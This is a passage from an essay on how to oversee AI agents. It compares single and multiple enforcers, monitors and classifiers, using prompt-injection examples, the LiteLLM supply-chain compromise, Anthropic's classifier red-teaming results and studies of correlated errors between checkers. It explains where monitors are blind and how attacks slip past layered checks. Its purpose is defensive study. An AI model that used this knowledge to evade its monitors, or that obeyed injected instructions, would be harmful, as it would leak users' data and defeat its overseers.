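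The enforcer can simply keep a list of the tools that the agent may still use and allow calls only to those tools. When the agent reads untrusted content, the enforcer removes every tool that a hidden instruction could call. Dongol calls this a fence. If the insurance company's agent only has to summarise a letter for an employee, the enforcer would revoke the email tool when the letter arrives, so the hidden instruction to send the customer list would fail.

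Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent with the same plan and enforcer that never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker observes different results. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for each of its leaks, some input from the attacker would also make the reference agent reveal the difference between those secrets. For example, an agent's job might be to send its owner's calendar to people who request a meeting. This agent passes the test even if it obeys a hidden instruction to send the calendar, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information.

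The main theorem covers agents with a fence, provided that nothing ever restores the revoked tools. It holds for every plan, even if the attacker makes the model behave as badly as possible within stated limits. The proof requires only that the enforcer start refusing the dangerous calls no later than the first untrusted read, keep refusing them until a fresh session, and not change its own state when it refuses. An injected call then has no effect, and the agent continues as the reference agent would. These requirements don't depend on the plan, so one proof about the enforcer covers all plans. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole theory of about 31,600 lines. AI models helped write the proofs, which matters little for their correctness, but people still had to check that the definitions mean what they should.

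The theorem has considerable limits. Each injection must consist of a single call, and the model must obey on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker is assumed to see the content and order of messages but not their timing. The software around the agent must also meet seven assumptions, including that every call and every read goes through the enforcer, that refusals have no effect the attacker can see, and that a new session erases everything the model kept from the old one. The theorem does not apply to agents whose model chooses every call, which include many coding agents. It covers leaks of data but not harmful actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file. It also does not require the agent to remain useful, so an enforcer that refuses everything would satisfy it. If the agent's job is to reply to the letter by email, the enforcer blocks the reply.

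Two of Dongol's results bear on the choice between one enforcer and several, though it doesn't compare them. In one example, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then locks the sending tool, so the secret can escape before the lock takes effect. If one service controlled the inbox and another controlled outgoing mail, the inbox service would have to wait for the other to confirm the lock before releasing the email. An enforcer with a single state avoids that coordination. Dongol also describes an agent that is secure with only an inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but leaks with both. Two teams could therefore each correctly verify their own tool and still end up with an insecure agent.

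### One break-in takes everything

A combined component often holds the policies, credentials and logs, so an attacker who breaks in can use the credentials, change the policies and delete the evidence. LiteLLM is close to this arrangement. It describes its product as one control plane for agents, models and tools, with credentials, spending limits and audit data attached to each caller. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* warns that a compromise at this layer exposes all of a customer's model providers, not just one service.

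On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) estimates that they were available for about 40 minutes. The package has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attackers' mistake helped expose it. The malware kept launching copies of itself until one user's computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the package, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

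LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it ran while building its software. Snyk dates the start to 19 March, when attackers redirected version labels for Trivy's build tool to a malicious release. Supporters of small components can fairly cite this incident too, because Trivy was an extra security component that gave the attackers a way in without adding a barrier they had to defeat.

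The incident is weaker evidence against combining the overseers than it first appears. The malware searched the whole machine, so it could have stolen the same keys from inside a small date-formatting library. The thieves benefited because a lot of outside code could reach the credentials, and separating the monitor from the enforcer on that machine would not have helped. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image escaped because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

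LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026 the new safeguards failed too, and LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. This time the version also reached the container registries. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that the release had come from LiteLLM's pipeline. Attestation could have failed in the same way, because a company that took its expected hash from the malicious release would have received a report confirming that it was running that release.

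Supporters of a single component reply that LiteLLM is combined but not small, and that a smaller component offers fewer ways in. In 2026 LiteLLM disclosed the forged-header flaw in its management pages and a flaw in its API key checks that let an attacker send commands to its database. An enforcer with no database and no management website would have neither flaw, and if it had no outside dependencies, nobody could poison one. This is a good reply for these cases, but even a tiny enforcer has to be built and released, and the October attack came through that process. A small component that holds every credential also remains an attractive target, and the 2% in the calculation above could rise if a successful attack becomes more valuable.

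### Can a language model be part of a small trusted component?

The software that runs a language model can be fairly short, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that reviewers cannot read like a list of rules. Attestation can confirm which numbers the machine loaded, but not what the model will do with a hostile email that nobody has seen before.

Both systems above keep the model out of the trusted component. Omega runs it at the lowest privilege level, and Dongol assumes the attacker can choose how the model follows instructions. Under that assumption, spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, fails however the text is marked. Dongol proves that a trusted filter, applied to untrusted text before the model reads it, works if it removes every instruction the model might obey. A program that accepts only data in a fixed format might meet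 that condition. A second language model could be trained to filter out instructions, but nobody could prove that it always removes them all.

Testing, the alternative to proof, has a poor record here. Dongol cites research in which attackers got past twelve defences by adapting to each one, even though the reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. Attackers look for cases that the testers did not think of, and tests do not measure errors on those cases.

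A company can still use a language model for oversight if the model can add refusals but can't overrule the enforcer's. The model may refuse legitimate emails, which disrupts work but doesn't leak the customer list. This limit keeps the model outside the trusted computing base for the rules, provided it runs where it cannot alter the enforcer.

However, fixed rules cannot do everything a monitor does. The monitor that detected a suspicious order of events in the insurance company's session had to interpret those events, which short rules can rarely do. The company would probably need a language model for this, and putting one inside the trusted component would make the whole component impossible to verify. It would do better to keep a small enforcer that people can verify and run the monitor outside it, accepting that they can only test the monitor, not verify it.

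## What does an overseer miss when it sees only part of the activity?

Running the monitor outside a small enforcer divides the work between them, and usually the evidence too. The enforcer may receive one tool call at a time while the monitor reads the whole session, or each tool may have its own enforcer that receives only the calls to that tool. In this section, components are "separate" if they receive different information, even if they share a machine and an administrator.

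Supporters of combining the overseers argue that harm often results from several steps that are each harmless alone. If each check covers only one step, the whole harmful sequence can pass.

### A leak that every check approves

Suppose a customer of the insurance company claims for an injury and hires a lawyer. The company keeps a confidential note of its reserve, the sum it has set aside for the claim and expects to pay. At ten o'clock the company's agent reads the note to prepare a summary for a manager. At eleven the lawyer writes to ask whether an offer is coming, and the agent replies that the company has £40,000 in mind.

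The enforcer on the file store allows the first step, because the agent is working on this claim. The enforcer on the email tool allows the reply, because the agent writes to this lawyer routinely. A content filter scans the reply for account numbers and medical details and finds only a sum of money, which many settlement letters contain. All three checks apply their rules correctly, but the reply still reveals the company's negotiating position to the other side.

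Making either enforcer stricter would not help much, because the agent has to read reserve notes to write the manager's summary and has to write to lawyers to settle claims. The company wants to block the email only if the agent has already read the note, so whatever checks the email needs a record of the earlier read. Surapani and colleagues call this path-aware enforcement and give the same pattern as their example, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email.

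Some harm comes from combining sources and involves no suspicious final step. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location and contacts may infer a relationship that none of the three discloses. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. The requirement to limit what an agent may piece together from permitted sources was the only one on which no family scored above "partial". Two of the researchers assigned the ratings, which cover only the literature they reviewed, but the gap is large enough that other raters would probably have found it too.

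An overseer that sees everything in one session can still miss violations that involve more than one session. For example, a company might have to make the same offer to two customers with identical claims. Each offer letter could be proper on its own, but the company would be in breach if the offers differed. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) studies violations that exist only between two compliant runs. For one class of them, it proves that a monitor cannot detect any if it examines runs one at a time and never flags a compliant run. A more capable model would not fix this, because the monitor needs access to both runs.

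### What each placement can observe

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where an enforcement point can sit:

| Placement | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | The name and arguments of the proposed tool call | Earlier steps, unless another component supplies them; calls that take another route |
| Guard in the software that runs the agent | Steps, tasks, sub-agents and the history of the run | Activity outside that software |
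| Wrapper around one tool | That tool's arguments, such as an email's recipient | Earlier steps; hidden side effects of the tool |
| Gateway or tool server | The resource, the operation and the details in the caller's access token | The user's task; whether untrusted text prompted the call |
| Sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | Whether an email or a transfer fits the user's task |
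| Check at the service itself, such as the mail server | The resource and the operation | Often everything about the caller except whose credential it is using |

A check closer to the resource is harder to bypass but has less context than one closer to the model. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise her week, and one invitation contains a request to send her salary to an outside address. A guard in the software that runs the agent can refuse both the salary lookup and the email if it records where each piece of text came from, because the user asked only for a summary and the request for her salary came from an outsider's text.

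A wrapper around the email tool could detect that the recipient was outside the company, but it could not distinguish this email from one the user had requested. A gateway without the history would have to refuse all outside email or let this one through. If a sub-agent sent the email by a route that avoided the guard, only a check at the mail service would be certain to stop it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. They reasoned through this case without testing it on a working system, but the limits they describe follow from what data reaches each point.

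Partial visibility is a problem for both separate and combined oversight. Separate enforcers at the six places would each observe only part of the activity. A combined component placed at the gateway would observe only the activity that passes through it. To observe everything, it would need connections to several of the six places, and it would then resemble a single decision point with many enforcement points.

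### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of rules about sequences. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine serves as their example. In their scheme, a rule has four inputs:

- the agent's identity
- the steps it has completed so far
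- the action it proposes
- a shared state, which holds facts about other agents' activity

The rule returns a number from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is usually based only on the agent's identity and the type of action. It can allow an agent to read a database and to send email, but it cannot forbid the email because of an earlier read.

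One of their sample rules shows how the agent's history changes an action's score. If the action would send data outside, its score is the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, divided by the top of the sensitivity scale. Any other action scores 0. Suppose the reserve note has a sensitivity of 4 on a scale up to 5, and the agent has touched nothing sensitive before it. The same email to the lawyer scores 0 before the agent reads the note and 4/5 = 0.8 afterwards. The engine then allows the email, pauses it for a person's approval or blocks it, depending on thresholds the company sets.

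The engine can keep a short record for each task instead of rereading the whole history at each step. The record has entries such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval. The work of updating it doesn't grow with the length of the session, and it preserves everything that the paper's sample rules need from earlier steps. This weakens the case for combining the enforcer with the monitor, because the enforcer can apply these rules without access to everything the monitor reads. But the designer has to choose the entries in advance, so the record will not contain the fact that reveals a kind of harm nobody expected.

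An overseer also needs the shared state to enforce rules that involve several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each acts within its permissions, but restricted information from both sides may now be in one place. Neither agent's own history shows a breach, so the overseer has to check a record that covers both.

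A shared record can be out of date. In Kyvvu's engine, updates take time to reach every part of the system, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. If one of the insurance company's agents read the reserve note and another wrote to the lawyer half a second later, the email check might use a record that did not yet include the read. Making every check wait for the latest record would prevent this but slow the agents down. The authorization language in *Agenra* (2026) also lets rules depend on earlier calls. Its core has machine-checked proofs, but they cover only calls that arrive one at a time.

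Combining every rule in one decision point can also increase false denials. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as 1 minus the product of the chances that it complies with each rule. If ten rules each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The engine might block that action even though every individual score was low. The formula assumes the rules are independent, and Kyvvu's scores currently measure severity and are not tested probabilities, so the real risk may be very different from 40%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a log-only mode before letting them block actions.

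### Checking before or after an action

An engine that checks an action before it runs can't take the result into account. An engine that reads the logs afterwards can, but in the insurance example it would report the leak only after the lawyer had the figure.

Checking afterwards is sometimes the only option, for example when another company runs the agent and supplies only its logs. The findings are still useful, because the company can refuse to start the agent's next task. But when the agent might send an email that can't be recalled, Kaptein and colleagues are right to treat checking afterwards as a fallback.

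Checking actions before they run doesn't guarantee a full view either. If an agent writes a program and runs it as a single step, the policy engine may record one action even though the program both reads the reserve note and sends the email. A sandbox that reported each of the program's operations could help, but Kaptein and colleagues consider integrating one with the policy engine an open problem.

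An enforcer also cannot apply a rule that nobody wrote, as *Agenra* points out. One response is to have a language model read the full conversation each time the agent tries to change something. *NOMOS* (2026) reimplemented such a design and found that it increased the mean running time of simulated airline tasks by 74%. The design made 347 additional model calls over 250 simulations, while a gate with fixed rules made none and took only microseconds. *NOMOS* promotes gates with fixed rules, so the comparison is not neutral, but a call to a language model takes far longer than evaluating a few rules.

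### Anthropic's change from partial to full exchanges

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured the effect of letting a check see more of the activity. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that prevent Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They act as policy enforcers because they can stop an answer partway through, though they work on conversations, not tool calls.

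Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers found ways past this pair. In some cases the answer looked harmless by itself, and its meaning was clear only when read with the request. Anthropic therefore replaced both with an "exchange classifier". It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches while Claude writes it, reading each batch alongside the request.

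Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half.

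That improvement could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and there would be roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the earlier answer classifier, so some of the gain may come from its size rather than from seeing more of the exchange.

Other results also suggest that the exchange classifier was more robust. Four attacks on the earlier system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic, so it did not become more robust simply by refusing more.

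The drawback was a 50% increase in computation. Anthropic reduced it with a cascade, in which a small classifier examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier about three times its size. The first passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Only the second could refuse, so a false alarm from the first used some extra computing time but did not block the user. Anthropic could therefore make the first classifier very sensitive.

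| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single exchange classifier, but not all of the saving came from dividing it into stages. The updated second-stage classifier alone was three times cheaper than its predecessor, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else. Expert testers outside the main programme also found attacks on the cascade that worked across the questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

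In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already produced those numbers. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. Cunningham and colleagues think the pair works well partly because the two make somewhat different errors. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got Claude to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

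The final system refused slightly more traffic than the cascade did, but it cost an eighth as much. It still divides the work between two checks, one that uses Claude's internal state and one that is a separate model, but it no longer splits the exchange into two halves. Anthropic's experience therefore supports giving each check the whole exchange, but it provides little evidence about whether the checks should be one program.

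### Facts that the agent never receives

Even an agent that sees its whole session may not be the best judge of its own actions, because the decisive facts may lie outside the session. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, titled "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that only personnel staff and managers may read. The personnel department has put it there temporarily. Without anyone having bad intentions, the agent shares all three files with the engineer.

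Wu and Gong of the software company Atlassian built a benchmark, PhantomPolicy, from 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones of this kind. The tools return ordinary business data without labels showing who may receive it. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every case, and human reviewers labelled all 600 runs. The models broke policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs (95.3%).

Wu and Gong then added general company rules to the prompt, but did not specify which files and people the rules covered. Violations fell to 122 of 300, or 40.7%. The benefit varied widely by model, with violation rates from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

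They also applied two outside checks to the original 600 runs. One searched visible content for patterns such as sums of money and words about salaries. The other, called Sentinel, had a database of the organisation's people, documents and projects, including the labels that the agent never received.

Sentinel also keeps a list of the documents an agent has read during the session. Suppose the agent reads an overview meant for partners, then an internal financial report, and then tries to email a combined summary to Tom, who works for a partner company. Sentinel allows both reads and adds the documents to its list. When the agent proposes the email, Sentinel creates a provisional version of the database in which information flows from each document to Tom. It tests this version against seven rules, determines that the internal report is not allowed to reach an outsider, and blocks the email.

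| Check | Violations caught, of 304 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible content only | 122 (40.1%) | 5 | 68.8% |
| Sentinel | 267 (87.8%) | 5 | 93.0% |

The 304 violations include 18 in cases that were meant to be safe. Sentinel caught more violations than the content filter because it had facts that the filter lacked. It did not catch more simply by blocking more, since both checks raised five false alarms.

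These conditions are close to ideal for Sentinel. Wu and Gong wrote its rules to cover the same eight categories of violation as the benchmark, and gave it a complete, accurate database. They had also removed the clues that a content filter could use. The agents were instructed to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably increased the number of violations. Wu and Gong present the result as evidence that such detection is feasible, which is a fair reading.

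In a real company the database would have gaps. Wu and Gong tested the effect of missing entries using a set of violations, all of which Sentinel caught when the database was complete. With a random 10% of the entries missing, it caught 86.8% on average, and with half missing it caught 51.6%. An enforcer outside the agent can hold facts that the agent lacks, but somebody has to collect those facts and keep them current.

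Wu and Gong conclude that policy enforcement should be separate from the model's reasoning. Their results do not quite establish this, because they never gave the agents the same facts as Sentinel. A model that knew the staffing plan was restricted might well have left it out. The results show only that some component needs the facts, but there are other reasons to keep them outside the agent. An agent that held the confidentiality labels could reveal them, and a hostile letter could lead it to ignore them. An enforcer can look up the labels and return only "deny". Giving a reason for the refusal can still leak information. In the example, Sentinel's explanation names the financial report and describes it as internal.

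### Sharing information without merging the components

Overseers can usually get the context they need without being merged. In the insurance example, the enforcers on the file store and the email tool could remain separate programs with different keys. When the agent reads the reserve note, the file enforcer would log this in a shared record, and the email enforcer would check that record before allowing a reply to the lawyer. None of the studies above compares one merged component with several separate ones that have the same information, so they provide no evidence that merging helps beyond sharing the information.

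Timing is the main exception. If a rule depends on a read that happened a moment ago, a single decision point avoids the coordination problem in Dongol's example of the inbox and the sending tool. The enforcement points can stay at the file store and the mail service, and the monitor and the evaluator don't need to join them.

Sharing also has drawbacks, which depend on what the components share. A complete log can include the user's task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes the log a valuable target. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing it in two tiers, with the labels and decisions widely available to auditors and the contents open only to people investigating an incident.

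Sharing only labels exposes less information but causes more false denials. Once the record shows that the agent has read the reserve note, the email enforcer would hold a message about a meeting time as well as one that mentions £40,000. A component that read the messages could tell them apart, but the company would have to send it confidential text.

The shared record also gives attackers a new target. An attacker who deleted the entry about the reserve note could get the email through without compromising either enforcer. The record is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it, just as it must not be able to tamper with the enforcers' rules.

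Text is riskier to share than labels because it may contain an attacker's instructions, which a short label chosen from a fixed set, such as "internal" or "public", cannot contain. The company could therefore send the enforcer only the labels and give the full text only to a monitor that holds no keys. The enforcer would then depend heavily on the accuracy of the labels. When Wu and Gong removed the labels that show how widely each document may circulate and where each person belongs, Sentinel went from catching 100% of violations to 40%.

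## Do separate overseers make different mistakes?

Two overseers can run on separate systems and still make the same mistake. Suppose an attacker emails an insurance company, posing as its auditor, and asks for the customer list. The company has two checkers, both built on language models, that run on separate machines with different keys and administrators. If one machine fails, the other keeps working, and an intruder on one cannot alter the other. But both checkers read the same plausible email, and if it misleads one, it may well mislead the other.

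"Separate" here refers to errors. Two overseers are separate to the extent that they fail on different cases, wherever they run.

### How much a second checker adds

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two checkers, meaning the share of harmful actions that each lets through. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if the two miss exactly the same cases. Then

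P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of harmful actions that both checkers would miss if their errors were independent. The second adds the effect of shared errors. If each checker misses 10% of harmful actions, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and the square root is 0.09. At r = 0.5, 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of harmful actions get past both checkers. The company hoped a second checker would cut its misses from 10% to 1%, but it cut them by less than half.

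If either checker can block an action, adding a second one also blocks more legitimate actions. The chance of blocking a legitimate action is the sum of the two false-alarm rates minus the chance that both checkers raise a false alarm, which the same formula gives. The table assumes that each checker misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones.

| Error correlation r | Harmful actions that both miss | Legitimate actions that at least one blocks |
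|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

With equal error rates, a correlation of 0.5 halves both the extra harm that the second checker catches and the extra false denials it causes. But the two kinds of error can have different correlations. Two language models might be fooled by the same persuasive letters but raise false alarms on different emails. The second checker would then cause as many extra false denials as one with independent errors, but catch only half as much extra harm.

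### Programs that different people wrote

Doubts about independent errors are older than language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority result. This should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

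Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further test cases and compared their results with a reference program's.

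The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those too. Some of the causes were misunderstandings that careful people can easily share. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of angles was the same as comparing the angles, but the computer's rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

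Whenever that Virginia program failed, the Irvine program failed too, yet the correlation r between their failures is only 0.59. When two checkers have different miss rates, r cannot reach 1, so a moderate r doesn't rule out that one checker misses everything the other misses.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They said several versions might still be worth having, but the gain could be smaller than theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. The experiment refutes the idea that people who work apart will make unrelated mistakes, though it does not supply a value of r for AI overseers.

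Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. A company with good checkers would face a milder form of this problem. If each checker misses 1% of harmful actions and r is 0.5, about 0.5% of harmful actions get past both. The company would need about 600 harmful test cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss.

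### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

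Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. A shared base architecture added 8 points in the larger set, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when they were unrelated. In the smaller set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

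These percentages measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is different from r. A checker that can only allow or block has just one way to miss a harmful action, so the relevant measure for two such checkers is how often they are wrong about the same case.

Studies of language models as judges offer more direct evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that k judges with a mean error correlation of r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for this panel. At that correlation,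 adding more judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

That experiment treated the answer most of 100 people chose as correct, so some of the "errors" are on sentences that people also disagree about. But when Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed, that disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel.

Evidence is mixed on whether using different model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shops, and reports a mean correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the errors they shared.

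Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, these numbers shouldn't be used in the formula for misses, because a forecasting error is a distance from the outcome.

A company also has to choose how to combine its checkers' verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. If any one of several checkers can block an action, one correct objection is enough to stop it, but any checker's false alarm will also block an action.

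### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) grouped 130 models by accuracy and measured how much more models from different developers agreed than their accuracy alone would produce. This excess agreement rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same trend using a different measure. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so they support the trend only up to early 2025.

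The trend does not necessarily make oversight worse overall. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions, with r = 0.4. Both miss the same action 4.6% of the time. Their successors each miss 2%, with r = 0.7, and both miss 1.4%. The newer pair is safer, but its second checker catches 29% of the harmful actions the first one misses, compared with 54% in the older pair.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models will fail together. They collected free-form answers from 38 models and compressed them in pairs with a file compressor. Two answers that compress much better together than apart share patterns of wording and order. Tieman and Markou adjusted for how often each character occurred, then compared this measure of similarity with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

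Shared errors beyond those expected by chance were 48% lower in the most different fifth of model pairs than in the most similar fifth. When pairs were ranked by similarity of meaning instead, there was almost no such difference. The association was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was modest after controls, and on six it could have been due to chance. A company could use this method to shortlist a second model, but would still have to test the pair on its own cases.

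### Rules and language models as gates for agents

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the errors shared by five gates, which decide whether to block an agent's proposed actions. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
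|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For the two language models, the formula gives an r of about 0.43. All six pairs of models had correlated errors, including the three that paired GPT-5.5 with a Claude model. The rules' errors were not significantly correlated with those of any of the four models.

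Yang also calculates how many independent checks would produce each pair's joint miss rate. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, two language models matched 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, and the rules plus one model matched 1.9 to 2.1.

A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a combined system. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. The combined system caught nothing new, because the models already covered those cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, but it caught a few that panels of three models had missed.

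Under the formula, a worse checker can be the better addition. Suppose the company's first checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If the second checker misses 5%, with r = 0.5, both miss 3.8% of harmful actions, but if it misses 20%, with r = 0, both miss 2%.

Rules will probably help less in practice than they did in these tests. The developers had tuned the rules on some of the test actions and added rules after others exposed gaps. On 87 harmful actions from areas the rules did not target, the rules missed 53%. On another set, from a third party, every gate missed most of the harmful actions, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the language model's was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Also, nobody was trying to defeat the gates. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, and would then only have to get past the language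 model.

In Yang's study, a gate could refer a doubtful action to a person, as GPT-5.5 did for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the paper's conclusions. When referrals counted as misses, adding the rules to panels of three language models caught 86 missed actions, summed over the four possible panels, while adding a fourth model caught 22. Counting them as catches changed the figures to 31 and 21. For a company with nobody to review referrals, the relevant figures are those that count referrals as misses.

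### A check inside the model it guards

In their work on Claude's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe that runs inside the guarded model with two external classifiers of different sizes, which read only the text of the conversation. They found that the probe was the best partner for an external classifier, whereas it should have been the worst if physical separation produced independent errors.

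On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers.

The probe probably makes different errors because it uses different evidence. Neither distance nor different training examples can explain them, since all three checks learned from the same training conversations, and the probe even learned to reproduce the verdicts of another classifier, which Anthropic had built from a Claude model. An attacker can disguise a forbidden topic in riddles, which a classifier that reads only the text has to decode. Claude must also work out what a riddle means to answer it, and the probe may be able to detect that meaning in Claude's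 internal state.

The correlation covers the checks' scores, not only their misses, and the paper's text gives no figures for it. The test attacks also came from a fixed collection, so nobody had designed them to defeat this pair of checks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) suggests that an input that pushes a model out of its normal behaviour may also mislead every safeguard that depends on that model.

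Someone who took over the computer running Claude could switch off the probe, but not an external classifier on another machine. Two external classifiers therefore resist this kind of tampering better than a probe paired with one external classifier, but they are more likely to fall for the same disguised request.

### When one developer builds the agent and its monitor

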